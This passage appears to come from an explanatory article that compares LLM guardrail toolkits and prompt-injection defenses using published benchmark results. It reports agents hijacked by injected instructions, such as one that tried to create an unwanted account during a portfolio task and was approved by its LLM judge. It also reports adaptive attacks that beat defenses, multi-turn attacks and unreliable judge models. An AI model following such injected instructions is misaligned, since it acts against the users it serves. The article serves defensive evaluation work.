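Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta also compared PromptGuard 2 with other classifiers on AgentDojo, at settings that reduced utility by 3%. The larger PromptGuard 2 model cut attack success to 3.3% and the smaller one to 3.8%, while the best competitor, a detector from ProtectAI, cut it to 13.7%. The 7.5% in the table is higher than both PromptGuard 2 results, probably because it came from a more lenient threshold, which let more attacks through but interfered less with legitimate tasks. The small gap between the two models also suggests that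 an English-language application would lose little protection by using the smaller, faster model.

Meta ran all these tests itself, and AgentDojo's attacks were not written to defeat LlamaFirewall.

### Is Meta still maintaining LlamaFirewall?

Chennabasappa and colleagues released thirteen versions of the LlamaFirewall package between 23 April and 29 May 2025. The last, 1.0.3, was still the newest in May 2026. In 2025 Chennabasappa discussed extending LlamaFirewall to malicious code execution and unsafe tool use, but a year without a release suggests that work on the toolkit has slowed or stopped.

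In August 2026, Meta was still recommending the PromptGuard 2 classifier to developers on a website that also offered its newer Muse models. The page described the classifier as a companion to the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models and did not mention Muse.

Meta said in April 2025 that it uses LlamaFirewall in production, but its current documentation doesn't make clear whether it still does. In October 2025, Meta published *Agents Rule of Two*, design guidelines for agents. It says that following them reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically", a stronger claim than it has made for any of LlamaFirewall's scanners.

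## How well do the frameworks hold up in outside tests?

In outside tests, NeMo Guardrails caught most attacks on chatbots but also blocked many harmless prompts, and a Guardrails AI setup did worse on nearly every test set. On one agent benchmark, LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck prevented about nine in ten of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded, but on another it prevented only a little over half. How well these results apply to a real application depends on which checks the testers chose and how realistic their attacks were.

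### Attacks on chatbots and harmless look-alikes

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 guardrail setups on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts. The attacks ranged from plain requests for harmful content to jailbreaks in very long prompts. NeMo Guardrails ran with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

| | NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI |
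|---|---|---|
| F1 on the five attack sets | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Average time on attack prompts | 0.69 s | 0.35 s |
| F1 on harmless prompts that look harmful (PHTest) | 0.928 | 0.917 |
| F1 on harmless prompts from a jailbreak dataset | 0.640 | 0.620 |
| F1 on ordinary chatbot questions (Arena) | 0.858 | 0.920 |

On a set without attacks, the F1 score measures how well a guardrail recognises harmless prompts. Precision is 1, because everything the guardrail lets through is harmless. If it lets through a share *s* of the prompts, its score is 2*s*/(1 + *s*), which understates overblocking. By this formula, NeMo Guardrails blocked about 13% of the prompts in PHTest and Guardrails AI about 15%. On the jailbreak dataset, both blocked more than half. None of the 22 setups reached 0.9 on that dataset, so some of the prompts that Kumar and colleagues counted as harmless may be debatable.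 The Arena result is harder to defend because the prompts are ordinary questions, and NeMo Guardrails' score of 0.858 means that it blocked about a quarter of them.

NeMo Guardrails scored higher on all five attack sets than GPT-4o with only a short moderation prompt, and lower on all five harmless sets. It was stricter, but not clearly better at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing guardrail. They included it in the comparison, where it beat Guardrails AI on all ten sets in about a seventh of the time. They also don't say which validators they used for Guardrails AI, a serious omission because a different jailbreak detector could produce a very different score. It isn't clear which text each product checked, because the paper describes guardrails as checks on a model's answers, while its instructions for the LLM judges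 refer to users' requests. The scores are evidence about two particular setups, not a sound basis for choosing between the toolkits.

### AlignmentCheck on three agent benchmarks

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests defenses against indirect prompt injection. The only part of LlamaFirewall it tests is AlignmentCheck, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the judge.

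On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck cut the average attack success rate across four injection wordings from 15.62% to 1.74%. Meta's own test had found a similar drop, from 17.6% to 2.9%, with different agents and a different judge, so the result doesn't seem to depend on Meta's choice of models. Of the four wordings, the most effective succeeded 47.69% of the time without a defense and 4.32% with AlignmentCheck. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark, the rate fell from 2.66% to 0.10%, but GPT-4o already resisted nearly all of those attacks without a defense.

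Agent Security Bench was much harder, with attack success falling only from 31.04% to 13.75%. The benchmark's malicious tools resemble legitimate ones, which Ji and colleagues say misleads defenses that try to recognise the user's intent. In one case, a user asked an agent to compare the past performance of investment portfolios, and the injected agent tried to create an account. AlignmentCheck approved this on the grounds that an account might give access to useful data, although its output also described the action as not directly aligned with the task.

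AlignmentCheck had little effect on the agent's usefulness. Without attacks, utility on AgentDojo was 80.4% with no defense and 77.3% with AlignmentCheck, a loss of three tasks out of 97. Utility fell from 94% to 75% in the banking tasks but rose from 70% to 75% in the travel tasks, so some of the variation is probably chance. The false-positive rate was zero in the travel and office tasks, about 7% in banking and 15% in tasks set in the messaging app Slack. AlignmentCheck had a larger effect on average running time, which nearly tripled, and on the number of tokens, which doubled.

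### Access policies and redesigned agents

A defense can also limit what the agent is able to do, rather than judge whether an action looks suspicious. Progent, one of the systems that Ji and colleagues tested, enforces rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. For example, the airline could allow refunds only to the card that paid for the ticket. An injected instruction to send the money elsewhere would then fail even if the model followed it.

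CaMeL goes further and redesigns the agent. One model receives the user's request and writes a program that sets the steps in advance. A second model, which can't call tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and extracts the information the program needs.

| Defense | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, Agent Security Bench | Utility | Running time (no defense = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
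| None | 15.62% | 31.04% | 80.4% | 1.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | 1.74% | 13.75% | 77.3% | 2.8 |
| Progent, hand-written rules | 0% | 0% | 72.2% | 0.8 |
| Progent, LLM-written rules | 2.72% | 6.30% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| CaMeL | 1.21% | 7.15% | 59.8% | 3.5 |

Hand-written rules stopped every attack on both benchmarks without slowing the agent down. But Ji and colleagues point out that the rules relied on a lot of prior knowledge that a developer facing unfamiliar requests wouldn't have. When an LLM wrote the rules, it left gaps. For a request to pay a bill, it restricted which file the agent could read but not who could receive the money, so an instruction hidden in the bill could redirect the payment.

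CaMeL's fixed program prevents injected text from adding steps, but the agent can no longer change its plan when it learns something useful. Utility in the travel tasks fell from 70% to 25%. Ji and colleagues switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, so CaMeL's attack figures may be worse than they would be in a carefully configured installation.

AlignmentCheck is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent whose tasks are too varied for anyone to list the permitted actions. For an action that is dangerous and easy to describe, such as issuing a refund, a fixed rule protects better and runs faster.

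### How far the benchmark figures carry over

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports serious faults in the benchmarks. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection at every step, even if the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of one as a successful attack, though some of these tools are harmless. When the researchers let an undefended GPT-4o agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. AlignmentCheck's 13.75% on this benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in real use, although approving the unwanted account was still a mistake.

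AgentDojo has milder problems. Some of its injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, which makes the user's task impossible whether or not the attack works. Some scoring rules also count an agent as failing if it sends the right message and then an extra one. Fixing such faults raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. Ji and colleagues measured utility without attacks, so the overwritten information didn't affect those figures.

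A more basic concern is that AgentDojo's attacks are too easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced attack success to zero by adding one LLM that rewrote each tool result to leave out suspicious instructions. Because such a simple defense stopped every attack, AlignmentCheck's 1.74% attack success rate isn't strong evidence that it would stop harder ones.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, examined what existing tests leave out. They described injections by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the instruction and whether it changes the agent's memory. Each property has two possible values, so there are 144 possible pairs of values from different properties. Nine benchmarks together covered all but 19 (13%) of these pairs, but most of the attacks used a single visible instruction in plain language.

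Chang and colleagues then took 40 cases from AgentDojo and had an LLM write a new variant of each. The agent was GPT-5.6-Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model.

| Defense | Attack success, original cases | Attack success, new cases | Utility, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.5% | not given here |
| Small trained classifier | 0% | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor (an LLM that removes injections) | 0% | 7.5% | 90% |
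| CaMeL | 0% | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The undefended agent resisted all 40 original cases, so a guardrail had nothing to prevent there. Results for GPT-4o, such as those from Ji and colleagues, probably overstate how much a guardrail helps a newer model against the same older attacks. The new cases show that the newer model still needs protection. Chang and colleagues tested none of the three toolkits, and with 40 cases, a 7.5% rate is only three attacks. Still, the gap in utility between the classifier and PromptArmor is too large to dismiss.

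Detectors can also fail when only the format of the text changes. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared ten open detectors on injections in emails and in tables. Sentinel had the best F1 score on emails, where it caught 82% of the injections, but it caught 2% of those in tables. Training on a dataset can also inflate a detector's score on it. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that NVIDIA's NeMoGuard jailbreak detector came first on only one dataset, which was part of the detector's training data.

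All these tests use attacks written in advance. Attacks succeeded more often when researchers adapted them to the defense. In Ji and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, the success rate against AlignmentCheck rose from 0.84% to 3.37%. On the Slack tasks, the success rate against Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defense rose from zero to 30%. Published attack success rates therefore likely understate the risk from determined attackers.

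### Mistakes by the checking model

Critics object that an LLM judge is open to the same kinds of manipulation and error as the model it checks. The approved account is one example, but judges can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to fool them. Mozilla.ai ran a small judge model, FlowJudge, three times on the same set of tool calls. Agreement between runs was only about 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. FlowJudge gave one correct call two different scores across the three runs, with explanations that contradicted one another. It wasn't trained for this task, so a larger or more specialised judge may well do better.

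Layered defense is the usual response, and the developers of NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall recommend it too. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. The same misleading text may cause two LLM judges to err, but a refund limit in ordinary code doesn't depend on the text.

Every extra layer adds its own false alarms, and Ramnauth and colleagues warn that heavy layering can also cause delays and frustrate users. The argument for layering is convincing for a few well-chosen layers, particularly if one is a fixed rule, but adding more judges is a weak substitute.

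### Harm that builds up over many messages

Ramnauth and colleagues also object that NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI typically check individual inputs and outputs, while harm can develop gradually. For example, a person may show signs of distress over several messages to a support chatbot, even though no single message is alarming.

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on two collections of such attacks against Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In the harder collection, 91% of attacks succeeded without a guardrail. Most guardrails left the rate above 90%, and the best lowered it only to 64%. Meta's original Prompt Guard, the predecessor of the classifier in LlamaFirewall, made no difference. Wang and colleagues didn't test any of the three toolkits as a whole.

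NeMo Guardrails' flows and LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck look beyond single messages. But a flow covers only the sequences its developer thought of, and AlignmentCheck is poorly suited to attacks where the user is the attacker and the agent is doing what the user wants. The objection still has merit, especially for chatbots that hold long conversations about sensitive subjects.

Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model that monitors the whole interaction and can redirect it. They used this approach in settings such as at-home autism therapy, but acknowledge it can't provide absolute guarantees.

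### Stricter checks and blocked work

Kumar and colleagues argue that reducing the risk of harmful output necessarily makes a system less useful or harder to use. There is good evidence for a trade-off. In Wang and colleagues' tests, several guardrails that stopped the most attacks also blocked many harmless prompts, and one blocked 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

But their own results don't show that more security always means less usefulness. NeMo Guardrails beat Guardrails AI on nine of the ten test sets, including four of the five harmless ones, but was slower. Enkrypt's product beat Guardrails AI on all ten and was faster. Making a check stricter will usually block more legitimate work, but replacing it with a better one can improve both security and usefulness.

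Results also depend on whether a guardrail checks prompts or answers. Wang and colleagues tested GuardReasoner, a model that reasons before it gives a verdict, on each. The average attack success rate was nearly the same, 13.5% when it checked users' prompts and 14.1% when it checked the chatbot's answers, but it blocked far fewer harmless requests when it checked answers. A harmless question that sounds dangerous usually gets a harmless answer, which is easier to recognise. However, the user has to wait for the chatbot to finish writing before the check can begin.

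Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. Task Shield, another defense in Ji and colleagues' comparison, responds to a suspicious action by prompting the agent to return to the user's task instead of stopping the agent. It raised false alarms in 75% of the office tasks, yet overall utility was 83.5%, slightly higher than with no defense. It also used about 60 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, so this design would be expensive to run. The airline's assistant could apply the idea more cheaply by asking the passenger to confirm an unusual request before refusing it.
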